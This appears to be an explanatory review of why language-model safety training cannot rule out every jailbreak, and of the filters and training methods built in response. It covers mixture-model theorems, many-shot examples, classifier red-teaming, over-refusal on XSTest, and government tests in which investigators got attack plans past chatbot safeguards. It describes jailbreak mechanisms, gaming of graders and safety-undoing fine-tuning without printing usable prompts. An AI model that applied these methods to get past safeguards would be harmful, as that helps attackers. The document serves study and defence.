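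## Whether training can rule out every harmful prompt

Training can make harmful output very rare, but it probably can't rule out every prompt that causes it. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a model contains a badly behaved part, however small, some prompt will bring it out. Making that part much smaller lengthens the prompt only a little. The proof assumes that the bad part stays bad after any prompt and stays easy to tell apart from the rest of the model. These assumptions may not hold for a well-trained chatbot.

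### A model as a mixture

Wolf and colleagues write the probability that a model gives to a text as

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ is a badly behaved text generator, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad one before anyone types a prompt. The two parts could reflect different sources of training text, such as abusive forums and encyclopedias. They don't have to be separate pieces of the network.

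A prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the bad part after a prompt s is

αP₋(s) / (αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s))

so its odds are α/(1 − α) multiplied by P₋(s)/P₊(s). Suppose α is 0.001 and the bad part is 5,000 times as likely as the good part to produce the text of the prompt. The odds are then about 5 to 1, and the weight of the bad part rises from 0.1% to 83%. The network hasn't changed, but most of its next sentences will now resemble those of the bad part. Persona prompts may work this way.

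### The theorem

The theorem gives every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and uses three more quantities:

- **γ** is a negative number that limits how well the bad part can behave. Its average score is γ or lower after every possible prompt.
- **β** measures how distinguishable the parts are. In text from the bad part, each further sentence raises ln(P₋/P₊) by more than β on average.
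- **ε** is the margin allowed. The aim is to bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε.

Under these conditions, a prompt that achieves this exists, with a length in sentences of

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The main step of the proof is to average ln(P₋/P₊) over texts of n sentences from the bad part. This average is more than βn, so at least one text must have a value above βn, and using that text as a prompt multiplies the odds of the bad part by more than e^(βn). Because this factor grows exponentially with n, the prompt length needed to overcome a small α grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

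For example, ln(1/α) = 20, β = 5 and ε = 0.1 are plausible values given Wolf and colleagues' estimates for Llama models. With these values, the bad part starts with a weight of about 2 in a billion, and the formula gives 4.7 sentences, which rounds up to five. If training makes the bad part 1,000 times rarer, the formula gives 6.1, which rounds up to seven. The table shows the weight of the bad part if every sentence adds exactly 5 to the log-odds.

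| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad part, ln(1/α) = 20 | Weight if 1,000 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.0007% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 13% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 7 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Even extreme suppression of toxicity adds little to the guaranteed length. With InstructGPT's settings and a reward gap of 2, the ideal RLHF model would divide the odds of toxicity by e¹⁰⁰, which adds only 20 sentences at β = 5. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could protect a model in theory, but α would have to be around 10⁻²¹⁷⁰ to make the guaranteed length 1,000 sentences in this example.

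The theorem also extends to some common safeguards. A system prompt that asks for good behaviour helps, but an attacker can overcome it with a prompt that grows in proportion to the system prompt's length. Generating N replies and showing the user only the best-behaved one adds (ln N)/β sentences to the prompt the attacker needs, or about 0.9 for 100 replies in the example. In a conversation, the model's own civil replies count as evidence for the good part, so an attacker who starts too gently has to type more text in total.

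### The Llama 2 experiments

Nobody knows how to extract P₋ and P₊ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. For P₋, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to express the opposite of the personality trait agreeableness. For P₊, they used the original model. The two differed by at least 20 per sentence, which gives β of about 20.

They then gave the original chat model misaligning prompts of increasing length. Its next-sentence probabilities moved towards those of the disagreeable copy, and its average behaviour score turned negative after roughly three sentences, about where a curve fitted to the theory predicted. Llama's default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The switch was incomplete, as some replies still contained attempts to avoid the bad behaviour. A test with anti-immigration statements gave similar results.

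The estimates of β are shaky. The unmodified chat model stayed distinct from the disagreeable copy in one experiment, where it stands in for the good part of the mixture, but converged on it in the other, where it stands in for the whole mixture. β therefore probably depends a lot on the details of the set-up. Neither behaviour involves dangerous instructions, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about harmful compliance.

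When Wolf and colleagues repeated the test on the pretrained Llama model, β was about five times smaller for both behaviours. They therefore conjecture that RLHF lowers α but raises β, which would make bad behaviour rarer by default but easier to elicit deliberately. Suppose a pretrained model has α = 1% and β = 1, and RLHF lowers α to e⁻²⁰ and raises β to 5. With ε = 0.1, the guaranteed prompt length falls from 8.3 sentences to 4.7, even though the bad part has become almost five million times rarer.

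A fivefold difference in two tests is weak evidence for this idea. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the prompt length needed, so shorter prompts may work. Wolf and colleagues say that pretrained models are easy to provoke, so a longer length at which a prompt is guaranteed to work doesn't mean these models are safer.

### Where the argument could fail

The claim that α is above zero is hard to dispute, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, and the ideal RLHF model only multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so it never reduces a positive one to zero. The stronger assumption is that the bad part stays bad whatever text comes before it. Any model can be written as a mixture of two parts, but a part that starts an insult or a dangerous answer might still apologise and stop two sentences later. Recovery training, which teaches a model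 to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer, is meant to produce this kind of reversal. If it worked at every length, the theorem wouldn't apply.

The parts may also become harder to tell apart as the prompt gets longer. Wolf and colleagues show that their approach can still work if β shrinks as a power of the length. If the k-th sentence adds 5/√k to the log-odds, the attacker in the example needs ten sentences instead of five. But if the first sentence adds 5 and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches 10. The log-odds start at −20, so the weight of the bad part stays below 0.005% however long the prompt is. A chat model might also learn that abuse in a user's message is weak evidence of how the assistant should reply, which would make β small for the only text an attacker controls.

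The proof shows that a prompt exists, but it may still be hard to find because the proof relies on text from the bad part, which an attacker can't separate from the rest of the model. However, the researchers' stand-in was good enough to work on Llama 2. They also prove that if the log-ratio doesn't vary too much, most sufficiently long texts from the bad part would work. The required length is at least twice the original one.

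The theorem describes only the next sentence. One bad sentence is enough to insult someone, but not necessarily to give usable instructions. Wolf and colleagues say the argument could use paragraphs as its units instead, with different values of α and β. The theorem also covers only the model, not any filters around it.

### The statistical account behind E-RLHF

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion by splitting the prompt, rather than splitting the model into a good and a bad part. They divide the prompt into a concept, such as building a bomb, and a query, which is the wording around it. An attacker may change only the query. They assume that the concept determines which answers are possible and that the query only changes how likely each one is.

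Researchers have proved that a model that predicts its training text well will also reproduce the harmful answers in it. They assume that safety training makes these answers less likely without eliminating them. A jailbreak succeeds if it raises the total probability of harmful answers to a threshold p. This threshold can be low, because an attacker who needs one harmful answer can expect to get it in about 1/p tries.

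Suppose a harmful concept has n possible answers, h of them harmful, and new wording can shift the model's probabilities by a distance d. The chance that a model produced by training can be jailbroken is then at least

1 − c(1 − Φ(a + d√(n − 1))), where a ≈ (h − 1 − (n − 1)p) / √((n − 1)p(1 − p))

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. The number c measures how densely training concentrates models in the region where they are too safe for the attacker to overcome, compared with an even spread over all possible sets of probabilities. The bound rises with the number of harmful answers and the strength of the attacker.

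The bound depends heavily on c. With n = 1,001, h = 100, p = 0.1 and d = 0.05, it is 93% if c is 1 and 30% if c is 10. Once c exceeds about 14, the formula guarantees nothing. Safety training is meant to pack models into the safe region, so c could easily be much larger than 14. Su and colleagues call their theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but it only holds if training hasn't already largely succeeded.

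Their change to RLHF, called E-RLHF, is more useful. The penalty in ordinary RLHF pulls a model towards the reference model's answers even when requests are harmful. E-RLHF gives the reference model a safer version of each harmful request, for example by adding an instruction to follow ethical standards. The model in training still receives the original request, but the penalty pulls it towards safer answers. In the earlier example with ten-to-one odds in favour of answering, the trained model refused 85% of the time. If the safer request made answering and refusing equally likely, the trained model would refuse 98% of the time.

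The measured gains were smaller. Su and colleagues tested a DPO version of the method on HarmBench with plain requests and ten kinds of attack. The average attack success rate was 42.0% with ordinary DPO and 37.0% with the new version. On 100 requests from AdvBench, the rates were 28.4% and 20.9%. The new version scored 6.6 for general helpfulness, compared with 6.8 for ordinary DPO and 6.3 for the model before preference training. The model was less safe when Su and colleagues also added the ethical instruction to harmless prompts. Wolf and colleagues' argument still applies to the method, since a reference model with a safer prompt still gives harmful answers some probability.

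### Examples as evidence

A 2026 study applies the mixture idea to prompts that contain examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, treat each example as evidence that shifts the odds between a safe mode and a harmful mode. After k examples, the log-odds of the harmful mode are

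ln(α/(1 − α)) + Σᵢ ln(P₋(exampleᵢ)/P₊(exampleᵢ))

where the probability of each example also depends on the examples before it. Harmful examples add to the sum, and examples of refusals subtract from it. The formula therefore predicts that a jailbreak will work more often with more harmful examples, a larger share of harmful examples, or stronger ones. The researchers add a correction for redundancy, which predicts that varied examples will work better than similar ones.

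All four predictions held in tests of seven models that accept images and text. With eight text examples, for instance, the success rate against GPT-5.4 was 12% when a quarter of the examples were harmful and 36% when all of them were. Almost any theory would predict that more and stronger harmful examples do more damage, so a harder test is whether the numbers fit the formula. If every example added the same evidence, and only the harmful mode gave harmful answers, the success rates for zero and four examples would determine the rest. The table compares the rates calculated this way with the measured rates for text attacks.

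| Harmful examples | GPT-5.4, measured | GPT-5.4, calculated | Gemini 3.5, measured | Gemini 3.5, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | (starting point) | 19% | (starting point) |
| 4 | 29% | (starting point) | 38% | (starting point) |
| 8 | 36% | 58% | 40% | 60% |
| 12 | 47% | 83% | 51% | 79% |

The later examples had much less effect than the first four. They may have been redundant, or the model may still refuse fairly often in its harmful mode. Both explanations fit the researchers' framework, but under either one a long prompt is less powerful than the simplest version of the theory implies. A decline in the evidence each example adds could also weaken Wolf and colleagues' theorem.

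Zhang and colleagues also looked for the two modes inside Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. They recorded its internal vectors under different sets of examples and fitted statistical models with one to four clusters. The two-cluster model fitted best after a penalty for complexity. This result gives the theory some support, but the clusters could just reflect the difference between refusing and answering. The result doesn't show that Qwen combines evidence by Bayes' rule.

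The theory does suggest adding examples of good behaviour to suspicious prompts as a defence. Doing this for every prompt cut the success rate of text attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B from 53% to 36%, but it lowered the model's score on ordinary tasks from 72.1 to 70.3. A version that used a detector to decide when to add the examples cut the success rate to 24% and kept the ordinary-task score at 71.5. Part of that improvement may come from the detector, because the system can refuse the most suspicious prompts outright.

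### A formula for when output turns bad

Two physicists at George Washington University have tried to predict the moment at which a model's output turns bad. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, represent each item in a conversation as a vector Pᵢ, desirable output as a vector B and undesirable output as a vector D. They reduce the network to a single attention calculation, which averages the vectors so far and picks whichever output has the larger dot product with that average. The model then produces n* desirable outputs before it tips, where

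n* = Σᵢ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B/T) / ((B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/T))

rounded up to a whole number, with a minimum of zero. T is a constant that depends on the network's design. The numerator is the head start that the conversation gives to desirable output, and the denominator is how much each desirable output erodes it. Delayed tipping requires B·D to be larger than B·B. This can happen because a dot product depends on the length of the vectors as well as their direction.

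Johnson and Huo illustrate this with B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5) and a neutral prompt A = (0.4, −0.3). With T = 1, a conversation containing A twice gives n* = 2. Adding two items at (0.2, 0.2), which lean towards D, lowers n* to 1. Adding two at (−0.2, −0.2) instead raises it to 4.

The paper appeared in the journal *Patterns* on 8 October 2026, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. News coverage emphasized the order of questions. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reports that the same questions about vaccines, violence and self-harm all got undesirable answers in one order and acceptable answers in another. The formula adds up its terms, so the order of the same items doesn't change the result. Order can matter only because earlier questions change the model's replies,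 which then become part of the conversation.

The evidence for the formula is weaker than the headlines suggest. The February version of the paper tested six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, including GPT-2, on three prompts each. The formula correctly predicted whether undesirable output would appear in 16 of the 18 cases, but always predicting immediate tipping would have been right in 13. Johnson and Huo report a p-value of 0.0007, which compares the formula with a coin toss. A method with the simple rule's 72% accuracy would get at least 16 of 18 right about 9% of the time. "Undesirable" also included incorrect, off-topic and garbled text, which small models from 2019 produce even when nothing in the prompt encourages it.

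Europa Press reports a somewhat better result from a later test, with 18 correct out of 19 for seven models. Reducing the network to one attention calculation may also matter less than it seems. In an example in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), adding the other parts of a transformer block moved the tipping point by only about one step. For large commercial chatbots, the February paper offers only a resemblance as evidence. It argues that the formula fits the pattern in a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT replies to high-risk prompts were harmful. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this directly, because the calculation requires the model's internal vectors.

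Johnson and Huo are less pessimistic than Wolf and colleagues about whether training can rule out bad output. They say that RLHF or DPO could in principle move B and D so far apart that B·D never exceeds B·B, so a model that starts well would never tip into bad output. But this would hold only for the kind of content the training covered. A new subject or an adversarial prompt could make B·D exceed B·B again, because training doesn't remove the competition between outputs from the attention calculation. They infer this from their simplified model and don't test it by comparing a language model before and after safety training.

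## Filters, newer training methods and how well they hold

Since training probably can't stop every harmful prompt from working, the companies behind leading chatbots also filter prompts and responses and look for accounts that misuse the service. Skilled testers have had to spend tens of hours looking for a serious weakness in the best filters. No company has kept out every tester, though, and in spring 2026 US government investigators got attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in less than 12 hours each. Almost all of this evidence concerns harmful compliance, and much less is known about filters for offensive language.

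### From the prompt to the account

Suppose a user sends a chatbot a disguised request for help with a chemical weapon. An input filter can block the prompt before the model answers. If the prompt gets through, the model may refuse. If the model answers, an output filter checks the reply, often while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off. The company can also review the account later.

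| Layer | What it receives | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The prompt | Openly harmful requests and familiar jailbreaks | Disguises it can't decode |
| Model | The system prompt and the conversation | Requests that resemble its safety training | Unfamiliar formats and conflicting instructions |
| Output filter | The reply, with or without the prompt | Harmful answers, however the user got them | Answers in disguised language |
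| Account monitoring | Many conversations from one account | Repeated attempts, or a task split into harmless-looking parts | Work spread over several accounts or companies |

Extra layers of defense help most when they fail on different prompts. If an input filter stops 90% of jailbreaks and an output filter independently stops 90% of the rest, 1% get through. If the same disguises work on both filters, 10% get through.

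Account monitoring can catch patterns that no single message reveals. OpenAI (2025) says that since February 2024 it has disrupted and reported over 40 networks that broke its rules. But *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) says that such activity is seldom limited to one platform and may involve several AI models, so each company may see only part of it.

Filters that check only the final reply are also a poor fit for agents, which use tools and store information as they work. Mia and colleagues found that an agent's planning, memory or tool use can be unsafe even when a filter blocks its final reply. Filters offer no protection once a developer releases a model's weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without a filter.

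### Constitutional classifiers

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which aim to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains these filters. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explaining school chemistry, for example, but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers of both kinds. Software translates and rewords them and adds known jailbreak techniques, while another model generates new attacks. The researchers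 fine-tune smaller language models on the results and on a large collection of harmless text, which is included to reduce false alarms.

After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the reply. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful replies but also more harmless ones.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, defined as one that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. It offered up to $15,000 per report and told the testers how the system worked. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. When the researchers required full detail, the best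 tester got answers to six questions across all attempts.

This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it would have been unusable as a product. Some testers took advantage of the automatic grading by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless, and others did so by getting very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points. Their best results may therefore overstate how much dangerous help they obtained.

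Sharma and colleagues later ran a sample of the testers' prompts on systems with different protections. The prompts worked 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% of the time on one with it. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Safety training made little difference, probably because most of the prompts were designed to get past it.

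An improved version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, was much more practical. It cut the success rate of computer-generated jailbreaks, including some that used techniques absent from its training, from 86% to less than 5%. It raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the service by 23.7%. A filter trained the same way on the prototype's broader constitution refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the range of forbidden subjects greatly affects the refusal rate.

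The researchers argue that imperfect protection still helps against projects with many steps. The best tester got six detailed answers out of ten, which they treat as a 60% chance of getting one at each step. The chance of getting one at all ten steps of a project would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But this assumes the steps are independent, and a real attacker could retry the failed ones or look up the missing information elsewhere.

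### The 2026 successor

The 2025 output classifier checked the reply without the prompt, so it could miss answers that made sense only with the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced both classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply and prompt together. This took more compute, so they added a lighter first check that flags exchanges for closer review.

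In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, which uses numbers that the chat model has already calculated. If x is the vector of the model's internal activity at a token, the probe's estimate of the chance of harm is

p = σ(w · x + b)

where training sets w and b, and σ is the same function as in DPO. A single odd token could trigger a false alarm, so the system averages the probe's score over recent tokens. By the researchers' estimate for a mid-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs 8 billion.

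The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system combined the two scores before making a decision:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works well because the two make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers tended to miss more of the same attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs with paid testers. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak gets the model to answer all eight.

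| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

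The reduction in cost is impressive, but the evidence for better security is weaker. At the first design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The designs also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

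The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. The paper contrasts the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but in its own comparison the older design's rate was only 0.073%. The two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

Getting past a filter can make the model's answers worse. In the same study, two attacks that disguised both the request and the reply cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Developers can't rely on this, though, because the newer Opus 4.6 lost very little accuracy under the classifier-evading attack that Zhu and colleagues tried.

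### Filters on Claude Fable

Anthropic now sells the same model with and without some of its filters. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This lets legitimate specialists avoid false alarms, but it makes vetting customers part of the defence.

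When the first version came out in June, the service passed flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of blocking them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this happened in less than 5% of sessions and sometimes affected harmless requests. The earlier study's 0.05% is a rate per exchange, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. At 0.05% per exchange, a session would need about 100 exchanges to have a 5% chance of a flag. Fable's filters also covered more subjects, and Anthropic had deliberately made them cautious.

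They still missed a jailbreak serious enough to prompt US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases when the models returned in July. This shows that a company can quickly repair a known weakness, but a test on one known technique is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

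In August, Anthropic relaxed the biology filter. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filter then blocked about 85% fewer requests, though it still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If most of the requests it stopped blocking were harmless, as Anthropic intended, the change reduced safety only slightly. Judging that would also require knowing how many dangerous requests now get through.

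The next version's results show why the model and its filters need separate tests. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The safety instructions in the website's system prompt improved its behaviour. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1, which has the additional filters. This doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks, and the company is still developing its severity scale, having published an early draft when it brought Fable 5 back.

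### Filters for offensive language

None of these results show how well a filter would stop a chatbot from insulting people. Anthropic's two studies cover only weapons, and there seems to be no public test of a hate speech filter on a similar scale. The method could probably be adapted, since a developer can write a constitution about hate speech as easily as one about weapons.

Existing toxicity classifiers would be a weak substitute, because they miss much veiled hate and often flag harmless uses of slurs. Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's replies are abusive, and a filter catches 75% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 replies, it would stop 75 abusive replies, let 25 through and block 999 harmless ones. A company might accept that many false alarms to keep a chatbot from helping someone make a nerve agent, but probably not to keep it from insulting someone.

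A filter that reacts halfway through a reply may also be too late to stop toxic output, because a single sentence is enough to insult someone. A weapons filter, by contrast, can let a few sentences through and still withhold most of what an attacker needs. A service that posts publicly can check the whole reply before posting it. xAI said it had begun doing this for hate speech after the Grok incident, but it didn't publish an error rate.

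### Reasoning over written rules

Filters don't change the model, so developers also look for better ways to train it. In ordinary preference training, a model learns the rules indirectly, from examples of good and bad replies. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 for its o1 series of reasoning models, teaches the rules directly.

In the method's first stage, OpenAI gives a model a request along with the relevant safety rules and has it reason about them before answering. Another model, which also has the rules, scores the results. OpenAI keeps the best ones, removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards answers that follow the rules.

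This should help with disguised requests, because a model that works out what a coded message means can compare the meaning with a rule, even if no training example used that code. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, the method made its models both harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests, although improving one usually worsens the other. Human testers could still jailbreak o1-preview if they kept trying.

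### Safe completions

Training a model to either comply or refuse works badly for questions with both good and bad uses. A student and a poisoner might ask the same question about a toxin, and a model can't tell them apart by the request alone. Safe completions, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, train the model based on the safety of its answer instead. The model can then explain the general science and leave out the dangerous details.

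The reward for a reply is roughly

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. For a question about a toxin, a full answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training would favour it over both alternatives.

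OpenAI reported that this approach made the model safer on questions with both good and bad uses, made its remaining mistakes less severe and made it more helpful overall. The method depends on the judge recognising which details are dangerous. It also doesn't stop a patient user from collecting several harmless answers and combining them, so account monitoring is needed to catch that.

### Spreading refusal through the network

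When a model's weights are public, attackers can change the network itself. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on a few thousand neurons, so an attacker can remove most of the safety training by switching them off. *Addition by Subtraction* describes a defence that gradually switches off those neurons during further training, while preference optimisation teaches the rest of the network to refuse.

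In tests, this training made four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba more resistant to attacks on individual neurons and to many ordinary jailbreaks, even though the training data included no jailbreaks. Attack success fell by up to 90%, but only for some attacks. The researchers didn't consider attackers who retrain the model, which is a large omission because Qi and colleagues undid most of Llama 2's safety training by retraining it on 100 harmful examples.

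### Over-refusal and combined defences

Researchers usually measure over-refusal as the share of harmless test prompts that a model or filter rejects. The 250 harmless prompts in XSTest all look dangerous, so the rate on that test is far higher than it would be in ordinary use.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) uses XSTest to measure how often models with combined defences refuse safe requests. It first tests 19 attacks on six models without extra defences. Old persona prompts almost never worked on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, and worked less often than asking plainly. But the most effective disguised format, with up to 36 tries per request, worked on 98 of 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o and 60 of 100 to Claude Sonnet 4.

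They then compared 15 defences, alone and in combination, and recommended three combinations. The strongest uses five guard models, some before and some after the chat model, and modifies the prompt. The table shows how the three combinations performed on two newer models, listing GPT-5.4-mini first and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite second. The researchers measured the delay on a small Llama model.

| Priority | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | XSTest prompts refused | Added delay |
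|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 100% / 96.3% | +1.4% / −0.5% | 7.6% / 8.0% | 2.16 seconds |
| Usefulness | 92.3% / 96.1% | −1.9% / −2.5% | 8.0% / 7.2% | 0.48 seconds |
| Low memory use | 90.4% / 84.8% | −6.3% / −10.1% | 1.2% / 1.2% | None |

Without the added defences, neither model refused any of the XSTest prompts. Of the defence combinations, the low-memory one refused the fewest but reduced answer quality the most, so a defence can do well on XSTest and still make answers worse for ordinary users.

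Luo and Han's results also show that filters share some weaknesses. On two older models, one output filter removed 67.0% of attack success and another removed 70.8%. With both in place, 16% remained, compared with the roughly 10% expected if they failed independently.

All of these figures concern harmful compliance, and they probably overstate how well the defenses hold. Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models. An attacker who knew about the filters would choose or design attacks to get past them, as Anthropic's paid testers tried to do.

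Improving a model's safety training can also make it refuse more harmless requests, as happened when Ma and colleagues trained models to decide whether to comply before answering. OpenAI's and Anthropic's results suggest that better methods can improve both safety and helpfulness, but making a given filter stricter will still block more harmless requests.

### Government tests

The UK's AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, but its experts have advantages that most attackers lack. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without protections and access to its internal monitoring models. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its classifiers. A jailbreak that takes these experts several hours to find could take an outsider much longer.

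The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested chatbots more as an ordinary user would encounter them. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its investigators secretly tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two produced plans for bombings and two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. The investigators used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were viable.

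Every chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators persisted and got past them each time with common techniques. In one case, the company locked the account only after the chatbot had provided the information, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026).

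The companies objected that GAO had no control group to show whether someone with a search engine could have found the same material. This is a good objection to claims about how much the chatbots help an attacker. GAO says the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. A control group would have tested that comparison, but it wouldn't change the finding that the safeguards failed.

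The companies also said they had strengthened their safeguards since the May test. GAO gave each chatbot only one of the two scenarios and didn't reveal which chatbot produced which plan, so the results can't be used to estimate a success rate or rank the companies. The results don't contradict Anthropic's studies either. Those classifiers were trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their rules may not cover conventional bombs or attacks on the grid.

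Some chatbots may help users plan violence without a jailbreak. ASIS International describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which researchers posed as people planning violence. Eight of ten leading chatbots helped in more than half of their replies. Perplexity helped in 100% of its replies and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%. These large differences suggest many companies could make their chatbots much safer with methods their competitors already use.
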